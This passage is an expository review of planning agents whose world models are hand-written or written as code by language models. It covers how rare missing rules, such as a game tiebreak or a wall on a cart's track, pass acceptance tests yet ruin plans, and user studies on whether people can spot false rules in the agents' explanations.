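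| Missing cost or side effect | Driving doesn't drain the battery | Drives too far | A later action fails |
| Missing useful effect | Opening the fire door doesn't also open the gate | Adds needless steps or finds no plan | Someone knows a better plan |

The first and third mistakes make plans look better than they are, so the planner favors plans that rely on them. The other two make the planner miss good plans, as happened with the door wrongly marked as locked.

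More careful authors will leave out fewer preconditions, but they can't list them all. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the *qualification problem*. He illustrated it with a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river by boat, which also requires oars and a hull that doesn't leak. His solution, *circumscription*, was a form of reasoning that assumes nothing stands in the way except what the stated facts imply. Because of this assumption, every explanation from a planning domain carries an unstated condition. For example, "the door opens when the robot pushes it" means that the door opens unless something nobody wrote down prevents it.

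Most of these omissions don't change which plan looks best. A forgotten lock on the shorter of two routes does.

Planning researchers have developed software that repairs flawed domains. In 2023, Songtuan Lin, Alban Grastien and Pascal Bercher published a method that takes a plan people know to be valid but the domain rejects, and looks for the smallest set of changes to the domain that would make the plan work. This suits errors that rule out good plans. For example, if a caretaker knows that the robot can get through the door without a key, the software can find and remove the precondition that requires one.

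Finding an exploited mistake requires the opposite kind of evidence, a plan that the domain accepts but that failed in the building. The failure shows that something is missing from the domain, but not what. A failed push could mean that the door was locked, jammed or blocked by a chair. The robot's explanation at least leads the engineer to the faulty action. But if the domain can't express that a door is locked, rearranging its existing facts won't describe the problem correctly, and somebody has to go to the door, find the lock and add a new fact to the domain.

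## What happens when a language model writes the world model as code?

A language model trained on text about doors can guess that a door has a lock and write the lock into the world model before the agent has any evidence of it. Otherwise, a planning domain can't include a lock until somebody has found it. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis published in 2024, deliberately uses such guesses.

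Its agent acts, records what happens, and asks a language model for a Python program that predicts next states and rewards. It prefers programs that reproduce every recorded transition and also satisfy a condition that Tang, Key and Ellis call optimism. A program is optimistic if it predicts that some sequence of actions leads from the current state to the goal and a positive reward.

Suppose a robot has to reach an office behind a locked door. A brass key hangs on a hook nearby. So far the robot has only pushed the door, which stayed shut.

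1. The language model writes a program in which the door never opens. This fits the log, but no plan in it reaches the office, so the program fails the second condition.
2. The language model revises the program so that the door opens for a robot carrying the key. The log contains nothing about keys, so this fits too, and now there is a plan that reaches the office.
3. The planner finds that plan: fetch the key, go to the door, push.
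4. The robot tries it. If the door stays shut, the log contradicts the program, and the language model has to come up with another hopeful one, perhaps with a badge in place of the key.

Without the second condition the agent could stop at step 1, with a program that is true to everything it has seen and gives it no reason to do anything. It would be in the same position as the robot whose map wrongly marked a door as locked. Optimism gets it moving, and the failures are useful. If the environment is deterministic and one of K candidate programs is right, each failed plan rules out at least one wrong candidate, so the robot fails at most K − 1 times. (This assumes that no failure does permanent damage. A robot that tests a hopeful theory about wet floors may not get a second try.)

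Tang, Key and Ellis tried the system on box-pushing puzzles, grid worlds with keys and doors, and simulated household tasks. Step 3 is the interesting one for explanations. If someone asks at that point why the robot is fetching the key, it answers, "Because the key opens the door." This explanation is model-faithful, since the program contains the rule and the plan depends on it. But the robot has never seen a key open anything. It adopted the rule because the office would otherwise be unreachable, and it would give the same explanation an hour later, after the door has opened and there is some evidence for the rule.

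A fuller answer would be, "No observation contradicts the rule that the key opens the door, but none supports it either, and the robot is about to test it." To give that answer, the software has to record which rules the log supports and which it only doesn't contradict.

The agent at least tests an optimistic guess, because its plan depends on it. But nothing forces the agent to test a rule that its program leaves out.

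### The chance of missing a rare rule

Most systems of this kind, including Lehrach and colleagues', accept a program once it reproduces some recorded games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a July 2026 preprint, Javier Aguilar Martín asks whether a program that passes such a test is good enough to plan with.

The test case is a chess-like game that Lehrach and colleagues invented, with infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5 by 5 board. A player wins by capturing the enemy general. In their version, the game ends in a draw after 100 moves, counting both players' moves. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more material if both generals are still alive at the limit.

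When both sides moved at random, the tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 games, or about 2.5%, because random players usually lose a general by mistake long before move 100. In skilled play, between two copies of the planner with the true rules, the paper reports that the tiebreak decided about half the games. That looks high, because the tiebreak can only decide games that reach the limit, and the paper counts 43% of skilled games reaching it in one measurement and 28% in another. Either way, the tiebreak matters far more in skilled games than in random ones.

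Suppose the acceptance test uses N random games, and the rule decides each of them with probability r. A single game fails to show the rule with probability 1 − r. The games are independent, so the probability that none of them shows it is

(1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this probability is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. A program without the tiebreak can get a perfect score on those tests because the tiebreak never comes up in them. The probability drops below 1% at N = 180 and is about 0.6% at N = 200.

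Moving the limit changes how rare the rule is. The rates in the second column come from 3,000 random games each.

| Move limit | Random games that the tiebreak decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Chance that 200 games miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 26% |

Only fresh games count towards N. Checking a revised program against the same 40 games can't reveal a rule that never comes up in them. Using fresh games for every attempt causes a different problem if the system stops at the first program that passes. With 120 games per attempt, a single batch has a 4.6% chance of missing the tiebreak, but the chance that at least one of seven batches misses it is 28%. In one of the paper's experiments, 6 of 20 programs from the smaller language model passed without the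 tiebreak in roughly this way.

### What the missing rule cost

Aguilar Martín measured the damage in two experiments. The first used no language model. One player planned with a hand-written copy of the game that lacked the tiebreak, and its opponent planned with the true rules. Both ran 600 simulations per move, and the true rules decided the results. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, so two equal players should each average about 0.5.

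In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak and 20 from the complete rules. Only the programs that passed the acceptance test went on to play.

| Program that the player searched | Passed the test | Score (95% interval) | Loss compared with a fair match (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | | 0.495 (0.475 to 0.515) | |
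| Hand-written, no tiebreak | | 0.404 (0.384 to 0.424) | 0.091 (0.065 to 0.117) |
| Language model, tiebreak left out of the rules | 9 of 20 | 0.345 (0.317 to 0.374) | 0.154 (0.135 to 0.173) |
| Language model, complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 (0.451 to 0.491) | 0.024 (0.000 to 0.047) |

The first two rows are based on 2,400 games each. They provide the clearest evidence because the two programs differ only in the tiebreak. The hand-written program without the tiebreak lost 1.6 games for every win, although at least 98% of its answers were right in the positions the planner visited.

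The third row shows that the problem also arises when a language model writes the program. Ten of the 20 samples happened to include a game decided by the tiebreak, and none of those ten programs passed. Of the other ten, one got the ordinary rules wrong, and the nine that passed all did worse in play. The loss is larger than in the hand-built experiment, and Aguilar Martín suggests that the programs had other faults as well. The fourth row partly supports this, since programs written from complete rules also did slightly worse. Subtracting their loss of 0.024 leaves about 0.13, which is still above the 0.091 in the hand-built experiment, but the intervals are wide enough for the two results to be consistent.

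If a program omits the tiebreak, a planner that is behind on material at move 95 may shuffle a piece back and forth, with the explanation "This holds the draw." The explanation accurately describes the search, but the move loses in the true game.

### When passing the test was enough

The same preprint reports a null result. GPT-5.x models of two sizes wrote 30 programs for three smaller or fully specified games: tic-tac-toe on a 6 by 6 board, the chess-like game without the tiebreak, and a board game called Trike. Twenty-three programs passed a test of 40 random games. None of these was noticeably worse on the positions the planner visited than on the test positions, and the largest difference was 0.8 percentage points.

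For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín could check all 16,167 transitions from the 5,478 reachable positions. One program that had passed the random test also matched the true rules on every transition. Its only mistakes were about which moves are legal after the game ends, which a planner never queries.

It was also hard to find a dangerous rule, one that matters in skilled play but rarely comes up in random play. Of six candidate rules, five of them for Connect Four, every one that strongly affected skilled play also came up often in random play. The rarest of these appeared in 12% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would miss it only 0.6% of the time. In Connect Four, random players also reach whatever a planner can force. The chess-like game is different because random games there tend to end early, while skilled games often last longer.

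### Why more examples didn't help

To fix this, Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model games decided by the tiebreak, including 54 real examples and up to 12 rounds of revision, but none of the resulting programs included the rule. In the largest trial, two sizes of GPT-5.4 wrote 120 programs from the incomplete rules and 40, 120 or 200 games. Using 200 games exposed the error in the larger model's programs, none of which passed the test, but all 120 programs in the trial still lacked the tiebreak.

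Aguilar Martín found and reported a flaw in the experiment. The software cut its error messages short, so the language model rarely saw the correct answer. After the fix, 12 more programs still lacked the rule, and 9 of them were correct except for the tiebreak. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

The preprint calls this translation rather than inference. The models turned the description they had into code and gave the description priority over the data. In one of two spot checks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatched positions and concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". An explanation from such a program omits whatever the human specification left out, even when the log contains evidence of it.

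### Wrong about what a player knows

A program for a game with hidden information also has to infer what an opponent might be holding. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, to show how an error in that inference can pass unnoticed. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, which determines which one of two moves is safe on each turn, so every safe move reveals the player's type. A player who makes an unsafe move loses immediately. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type, and the better guesser wins.

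A hand-written program was right everywhere except in the final round, where it reversed the opponent's type. A random player survives eight turns with probability 1/256, so both players survive in about one game in 65,536. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, but it lost all 1,200 of its games against a player with the correct program. Two players with the correct program always draw. The faulty program's explanation for a guess would be "The opponent's moves show that its type is 1", when the moves prove that the type is 0.

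In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote code for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, but the rules didn't specify which square was hidden. The program got every transition right, but it was correct about what a player could see in 2% of cases. No number of transitions would have exposed the mistake, because a log of complete positions doesn't record what each player can see.

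### The cart and the missing wall

The sequel, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026), moves from board games to machines. It includes an experiment simple enough to follow with a calculator.

A cart runs on a straight track. Its state is its position x and speed v, and the action a is a push between −1 (full power left) and 1 (full power right). Each step lasts a tenth of a second:

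v′ = v + 0.1 × (3a − 0.3v)

x′ = x + 0.1 × v′

There is also a wall, at position 8 in the main version. If x′ would be 8 or more, the cart stops at 8. The cart earns 0.3 points a step below position −6 and would earn 1 point a step above position 12, but the wall keeps it from getting there. An episode lasts 80 steps and starts near position 0.

The faulty world model has the same two equations but no wall. Full power to the right takes the cart from 0 to 12 in 33 steps in this model, which leaves 47 steps at about 1 point each. Full power to the left takes it to −6 in 22 steps, which leaves 58 steps at 0.3 points each, or about 17 points in total. The planner, a form of model-predictive control, therefore drives right. In the environment, the cart hits the wall after about 26 steps at full power and stays there.

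Replanning doesn't help. At every step the planner measures the true state, position 8 and speed 0, and plans again. The program predicts that full power will take the cart from there to position 12 in 18 steps, so the planner applies full power. The cart doesn't move, and at the next step the program again predicts that reaching the goal will take 18 steps.

If someone asks what the cart is doing, a model-faithful explanation would be:

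> The cart is driving right because that takes it past position 12, where it earns 1 point a step. Driving left would take it past position −6, where it earns only 0.3 points a step.

The first sentence is false about the track, but the second is true. The reason given would be the same while the cart was pressed against the wall.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs miss it | Return with the wall in the model | Return without it |
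|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

Moving the wall changes how likely the acceptance test is to detect it, but hardly changes how a planner performs when its model omits the wall. (The last row shows 0.94 because the reward fades in gradually, so a cart stuck at 10 collects a little of it.) Over 100 episodes with the wall at 8, the regret (the return with the wall in the model minus the return without it) averaged 17.72 points, nearly all the reward the cart could have collected.

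The preprint sometimes describes the result as worse than random, which is true of the average but not of most episodes. Random pushing earned slightly more on average over those 100 episodes, by 0.25 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.56), because a few lucky runs drifted to the reward on the left. The planner without the wall scored higher in 86 of the 100 episodes, though both usually scored close to zero.

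### Blindness in the game, exploitation in the cart

The cart clearly meets the earlier test for exploitation, which was whether the chosen plans run into the error more often than plans picked without regard to the model. The planner whose model lacked the wall hit the wall in every episode. Random runs hit it 1.1% of the time, and the planner that knew about the wall never hit it in 20 episodes. The plan looks good because the model falsely predicts that the cart can pass position 8.

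The tiebreak is better evidence of blindness than of exploitation. The program scores every position at the move limit as a draw, so it overrates positions in which its player is behind and underrates those in which it is ahead. As a result, its planner misses wins and fails to guard against losses. The planner may also exploit the error by heading for the limit when it is losing, in search of a draw. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* describes the planner as seeking out the blind spot, but skilled players with the correct rules also reach the limit often. Showing exploitation would require counting how often each planner reached the limit while behind, which the preprint doesn't report.

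Whether a planner exploits an error depends on how it searches as well as on the model. Aguilar Martín ran a second planner, with a different sampling method, on the same model without the wall. It lost almost nothing because its simulated plans rarely reached the wall's position. The omission was also harmless for an early version of the first planner. That version drew a new random push for every step, so the pushes mostly cancelled out and no simulated cart travelled far enough for the wall to matter. A planner that rarely searches that far would also miss a real reward there.

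Some errors that looked worse did no harm. A program with twice the correct drag failed every acceptance test, yet the planner earned as much with it as with the true equations. In another variant, the track had a smooth patch of extra drag instead of a wall. Leaving the patch out of the model improved the results because, with the patch in its model, the planner often planned too cautiously and took the smaller reward.

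### What the language models wrote when they saw the wall

The cart results so far come from a hand-written program. Aguilar Martín also gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini the equations without the wall, along with 40 random runs. In all 20 independent samples where no run hit the wall, every program the models wrote passed the test, and every planner that used one of these programs got stuck.

When the runs did include a collision, the results were very different from those in the board game. With the wall at 8, both models added the correct rule every time, usually as a line that returns position 8 and speed 0 whenever the new position is 8 or more. Across the cart and a similar pendulum that swings against a hard stop, they wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Some attempts shared the same data sample. The models succeeded on every attempt for 50 of the 56 samples (95% interval 78%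 to 96%).

Aguilar Martín suggests that a sudden jump in the numbers is easier to learn from than a game rule. This seems plausible, because the rule is almost obvious when a cart that should have reached 8.3 is at exactly 8.0, while the tiebreak only makes sense to someone who thinks of counting the pieces.

Not every model succeeded. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, wrote rules that applied only to slow collisions like those in its data, and the acceptance test rejected them. It had only three samples on each machine, so this result is only a spot check.

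Four of the GPT programs for the pendulum contained the real stop and an invented one on the other side. Claude wrote a similar program, with an invented stop at −1.4 mirroring the real one at 1.4. The programs passed because no recorded swing had gone far enough in that direction to show that the second stop wasn't there. Three of the four GPT programs also passed a second test on fresh data.

Guessing that the machine is symmetrical is as sensible as guessing that a key opens a door, but a mistake about the stop is harder to discover. WorldCoder's optimistic rule sends the robot to the door, where it finds out whether the rule is true. An invented stop makes swinging that way pointless in the model, so the planner may never send the pendulum there. The explanation "It doesn't swing further left because there is a stop at −1.4" would be faithful to the program but false of the machine, and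 ordinary operation could leave it uncorrected for years.

The third machine moves on a flat surface with two round sticky patches, and freezes when it touches one. Leaving the patches out of the model did as much harm as leaving out the wall, with an average regret of 19.75 points. This time the language models couldn't repair the program. None of the 156 attempts with data that included a contact recovered the rule for the region, even when the region was a square instead of a disc. Most often the models wrote a one-dimensional rule, such as stopping at a certain x.

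When the models were given the region's shape, a circle, but not its location, they found its position and radius in none of 20 samples. A three-line least-squares fit found both in 12, so the data were often good enough. When the models were also given the location, they worked out the remaining number every time. The difficulty therefore seems to be working out where a rule applies, not fitting its last constant.

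A few of the wrong rules were harmless. The machine freezes at its last position outside a patch, so neither it nor the planner's simulated machines ever enter one, and a program can be completely wrong about the interior without affecting any plan. On a version with a long strip in place of the disc, 19 of 20 programs from the larger model passed every check without describing the strip. These programs could still give a true explanation of why the machine stops at the edge, but not of what happens inside.

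All these experiments come from two preprints by a single researcher, and the second reuses the method of the first, so it isn't an independent replication. Aguilar Martín also designed the tasks for these experiments, choosing the tiebreak because it is rare and important and putting a large reward behind the wall. He doesn't claim that most rules in most games would produce such a gap. Most of the programs came from one family of language models. The results show that a program can pass a reasonable test and fail badly in use, but not how often this happens with programs that people write for ordinary work.

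### When the program is exact

A September 2026 preprint, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, shows how well the arrangement can work. Its test world is a simplified software team that can ship features, fix bugs or tidy its code. Shipping adds technical debt, which causes bugs. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the debt.

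A small language model received the complete rules in English and wrote them as a program. The planner tried every sequence of three actions in the program, took the first action of the best sequence, and repeated this process for 12 steps. It scored 7.5, the same as planning in the true environment, while random actions averaged 3.8. This tie is expected. If the program predicts the same outcomes as the environment for every sequence the planner tries, the planner will make the same choices with either one. It then has no model errors to exploit, and every claim about consequences in a model-faithful explanation is also true of the environment.

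The same experiment included the planner described earlier that used a language model to predict each next state and scored 0.0. Unreadable replies may partly explain that score, and the planner was so slow that it searched only two steps ahead. Neither problem affects the result for the exact program, but that result comes from one small world whose rules the language model had in full.

"Verified" in the title means only that a program runs and never breaks certain declared conditions, such as a stock count staying above zero. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed this test, but none was right in every branch. Accuracy also fell as the number of interacting rules grew. The small model's programs answered every check correctly with four rules, but were right 53% of the time with eight and 15% with 16.

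The preprint also has evidence from a different group that bears on the missing tiebreak. Several of the group's members work at Quome, whose repository hosts the software they tested. The group withheld the rules and gave language models only recorded transitions. The resulting programs were right on 33% to 43% of checks, compared with 100% for the program written from the rules. The largest of the three models, with 30 billion parameters, reproduced about 90% of the transitions it had seen but got only 33% of the checks right.

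The models missed the link between debt and bugs. Each step adds one bug for every four units of debt, rounded down, so debt adds no bugs until it reaches four, and a team that acts at random seldom lets it get that high. The group blames the data for this. Aguilar Martín's 120 programs suggest that the data aren't always the whole problem, since most of those samples did contain the missing rule. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so both accounts could be right.

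In a further experiment, a program tried to identify the true rule from 108 candidates. When it chose each action to rule out as many candidates as possible, it needed 11.2 transitions on average. With random actions it needed 14.7, and it never identified two of the five hidden rules. The successful strategy included deliberately running up debt to see what would happen. A planner that only maximizes its score has no reason to do that. While the debt is below four, its explanation, "Shipping now adds no bugs", is always correct.

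## Can people find a false rule by reading the agent's explanations?

The hopeful argument for explicit world models is that when a plan depends on a false rule, a model-faithful explanation shows the rule, so a reader who knows the environment can object before the robot moves. For example, a caretaker might read, "The robot chose the door because the door opens at a push." If she locked that door this morning, she knows the plan will fail.

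The argument assumes that the explanation mentions the false rule, that the reader notices it among the other details, and that she trusts her own knowledge over the program's. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, mostly with a video game.

### Five developers and 13 lost games

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a game they built on StarCraft 2. Each player has a base in each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce soldiers, which march down the lane and fight automatically. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

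The agent plans with a neural network that predicts the board 30 seconds ahead. It considers up to 20 of its own purchases and 10 of the enemy's in the first round, then 5 and 3 in the second, so one search tree can hold 3,000 two-round futures. People can read the network's predictions, because each predicted state is a list of quantities such as the health of a base.

Three of the system's main developers and two of the agent's designers spent about four hours looking for errors in 13 games that the agent had lost. The early rounds were unproductive, because nearly every purchase had the same predicted chance of winning. The team did better by looking just before that chance fell sharply, or where it varied a lot between purchases. They found several kinds of error:

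- A damaged base regained health, which the game never allows.
- The enemy had soldiers of a type that it had no building to produce.
- Two futures had different numbers of soldiers in a lane where neither player had bought anything.
- Two nearly identical purchases led to opposite forecasts of which enemy base would fall.
- The search continued after the agent's base had fallen, and gave the agent some chance of winning a game it had already lost.

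The last error can make the agent rank a losing line of play above a better one. The team also wrote a script to look for bases that regained health. In four of six lost games, the agent had predicted such a gain shortly before its defeat, sometimes of more than 10%.

So people can find false predictions in a search tree. But these five had built the agent and knew it had lost. The study also had no comparison group and no count of the errors they missed. Lam and colleagues warn that the amount of information may overwhelm people who search without a procedure.

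### Writing down what can't happen

Most of these errors break a rule that a person can state in one sentence. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool based on this observation, called CheckList for RL. The user writes a condition that the agent's predictions should never meet, such as "the enemy's top base gains more than 5 points of health", and the tool finds every prediction that meets it.

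The agent's developers tried this on one lost game, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. The enemy's top base gained health, which is impossible, in 26,540 of them (about 26%), and the agent's own top base did so in 2,403. Yet this agent won 80 to 90% of its games against other trained agents, so an impossible prediction is weak evidence that the agent chose badly.

The smaller number may matter more. Attacks look less worthwhile than they are if enemy bases seem to heal, but if the agent's own bases seem to heal, a careless plan looks safe and a planner will favour it. Neither count shows how often such an error determined what the agent bought.

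Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning then used the tool. None knew the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could, and produced 126. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and that 12 more would usually hold. About two thirds of these 110 rules were original, and the rest adapted examples that the students had seen. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about the permitted ranges of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered ten subjects.

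The other 16 rules were wrong because the students had misunderstood the game, so every prediction these rules flag is a false alarm. A caretaker who objects to the robot's plan can be wrong in the same way, for instance if someone has unlocked the door since the morning.

Rules of this kind work best for events that are impossible everywhere. Most doors open when pushed, so no general rule forbids it, and finding the error takes someone who knows that this particular door doesn't.

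### A procedure for reviewers

The US Army has used After-Action Review to debrief soldiers since the 1970s. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method for one person assessing an agent. Every three rounds of Tug of War, the reviewer predicts what should happen next, watches the rounds, describes what happened and why, and then sees the agent's explanation. In two qualitative studies, participants reported that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. When the explanation included the agent's predictions of future states, participants could show that some of those predictions were false.

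Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, followed this with a controlled experiment on people who knew this kind of game. Participants had to locate bugs, meaning the parts of an explanation that revealed faulty reasoning. Everyone could see the game and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the procedure. That group found more bugs and located them more precisely. Its members did better on every bug and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular one.

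This result is encouraging for the procedure but not for explanations alone, because the comparison group was shown the same false predictions and missed far more of them.

### Pictures of what the agent expected

Laypeople can also diagnose a failure if the explanation makes the mismatch easy to see. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* studied agents that generate the state in which they would have acted as the user wanted, and tested 70 people online in 2025. Participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple game whose recipes called for ingredients such as lava. The researchers had trained each agent in an unchanging kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed one object.

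Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the agent would have had to see to choose the right action. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the researchers changed | With the pictures (37 people) | Without them (33 people) |
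|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it did need | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it did need | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it did need | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The group with the pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort. Of these studies, this one is closest to the case of the locked door, because each agent had learned about a kitchen that no longer existed. But unlike the caretaker, the participants knew that the agent had failed, chose from a list that contained the answer, and could compare the expected kitchen with the actual one. The agents were also trained policies, which had practised in a world model but didn't search it before acting.

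The pictures also raised people's trust, even though every agent they had watched had failed. One survey statement was about being wary of "the tool", so some people may have rated the error report instead of the agent.

People can sometimes repair an agent as well as diagnose it. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users corrected a Mario-playing agent by responding to its explanations. Only one user failed to fix a bug that kept Mario from finishing the level.

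### When seeing the model made people worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the contrary evidence. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could also see the formula, which used either two features or eight.

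The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though seeing the $350,000 should have helped them spot the error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, had the same result.

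People who saw the two-feature version were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at noticing where it was wrong. So the problem wasn't that people couldn't follow the formula.

The evidence has limits. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula didn't differ significantly from the others in how far they departed from its prediction. The researchers invented the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no true price. They could measure only how far people moved away from a figure that was clearly too high.

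Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from the later experiments that the details of the formula probably distracted people from the odd mix of rooms. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them, showing the formula did almost no harm.

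### From apartments to planners

The result may not apply to a caretaker reading a rule about a door. The study's participants were laypeople with no special knowledge of the market, and "Each bathroom adds $350,000" is only a rough average. The Caretaker's rule, "The door opens at a push", is either true or false, and she should know which because she carries the key.

Planning looks harder in other ways. The longest formula had eight features, while a Tug of War tree can hold 3,000 futures and some code world models run to thousands of lines. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider readable. People's accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

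The unusual apartments also appeared only because the researchers included them, whereas a planner's ordinary search tends to find its model's errors.

The remedy probably generalizes better than the effect size. After-Action Review for AI also asks people to commit to a prediction before they see the explanation. For the parcel robot, this would mean asking the caretaker for her own route before showing her the robot's.

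### Whom a faithfulness score persuades

Someone who notices a rule still has to decide whether to believe it. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a score for how faithfully it described the model. The researchers made up the highlights and the scores so they could pair a high or low score with a sensible or irrelevant highlight.

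With chest X-rays, the doctors based their trust on whether the highlighted area made medical sense. The students tended to go by the score, though not all the results for laypeople were statistically significant. Expertise seemed to explain the difference, since students who had learned to tell male from female butterflies judged explanations about butterflies the way the doctors judged explanations about X-rays.

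With the experts' habit, the caretaker would not be misled by the false claim about the door, but she would also accept the unfaithful explanation about the muddy courtyard.

The laypeople's habit is more worrying when the world model is wrong. An explanation that accurately reports a false rule could correctly score 95% for faithfulness, and an office manager who knows nothing about the door could take that score as a reason to expect her parcel.

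### When the explanation corrects the person

So far, the reader has been checking the agent, but *model reconciliation* corrects the person's model to bring it into line with the agent's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that people find a plan puzzling when it isn't the best plan in their own model.

Let Mᴿ be the robot's model, Mᴴ the person's model, and π\* the best plan in Mᴿ. The cost of a plan π in a model M is C(π, M), which is infinite if the plan can't work in M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. A complete explanation is a set of changes that turns Mᴴ into a new model M′ such that

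C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′).

The robot's plan is then also the best one in the person's updated model. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation the same way.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. The explanation makes a single change to that person's model of the robot, adding the rule that driving requires a tucked arm.

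The software finds the shortest explanation by searching through edited versions of the person's model. In a standard block-stacking domain where the models differed in ten places, two or three changes were enough. But the search slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

A short explanation can also stop working. If the person later learns that Fetch has to crouch before driving, she will expect a separate crouching step, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. A longer explanation that gives both facts will still work whatever else she learns about the robot's model.

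The method assumes that the planner's model is right where the person's differs, as it was with Fetch, because every change to the person's model has to agree with the planner's. In the tests, Chakraborti and colleagues made the "human" models by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's model, so the human models contained nothing that the planner's lacked.

### When the person was right

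The caretaker knows that pushing a door works only if the door is unlocked, and that this door is locked. The robot's model doesn't include that precondition. The method compares her model with the robot's and deletes the precondition from hers.

| | Caretaker's model before | Caretaker's model after | The building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through the door | Impossible | 3 steps | Impossible |
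| Route round the courtyard | 7 steps | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Best route | Courtyard | Door | Courtyard |

The resulting explanation is "Pushing the door works whether or not it is locked." It meets the method's standards for a good explanation because it is complete, can't be any shorter, and agrees with the planner's model, but it is false. If the caretaker accepts it, she loses a true belief, and then nobody expects the robot to fail.

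If she rejects it, the same sentence is very useful, because the two models may differ in dozens of ways and the search has picked out the difference that determines the route. She can add her precondition to the robot's model, and the planner will then choose the courtyard. Chakraborti and colleagues mention in one sentence that the person may negotiate, for example to update the robot's model, but their algorithms only edit the person's model. Somebody still has to try the door to find out who is right, because comparing the two models can't settle that.

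The method doesn't help when both models contain the same error. If a colleague locked the door without telling the caretaker, the door is still unlocked in both her model and the robot's. The robot's plan is then already the best one in her model, so there is nothing to reconcile.

According to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title, older methods explained a plan in terms of the planner's own model and served mostly as debugging tools for experts. The caretaker of a robot with a false rule needs a tool of this kind.

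*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the person's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem, instead of trying to change the person's model. If the caretaker asks, "Why not the courtyard?", the planner has to find a plan that uses the courtyard, and she can compare it with the original. The answer still comes from the robot's model, so she compares 7 steps with a false 3. The method is more useful when the robot's map wrongly marks a door as locked. Asking "Why not the door?" then exposes the error, because the planner can't find a plan that goes through it.

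### Wrong rules and missing rules

A reader can check a *wrong rule*, which is in the program but false of the environment, by comparing a line of code with what she knows. A *missing rule* is true of the environment but absent from the program, so she has to recall it from her own knowledge and then look for it in the code.

The explanation of a particular plan can still expose an omission. The cart that drove into a wall had a model with two equations, both correct for open track. An engineer could check them carefully without finding a mistake. But the explanation of the cart's plan includes the claim that driving right takes it past position 12, and anyone who has seen the wall would know that this is false.

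| Error | Example | In the program | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule that favours the plan | The agent's base regains health | A false prediction | A false step in the plan |
| Wrong rule that excludes a better plan | The pendulum's invented second stop | A false line | Nothing, unless someone asks about the other plan |
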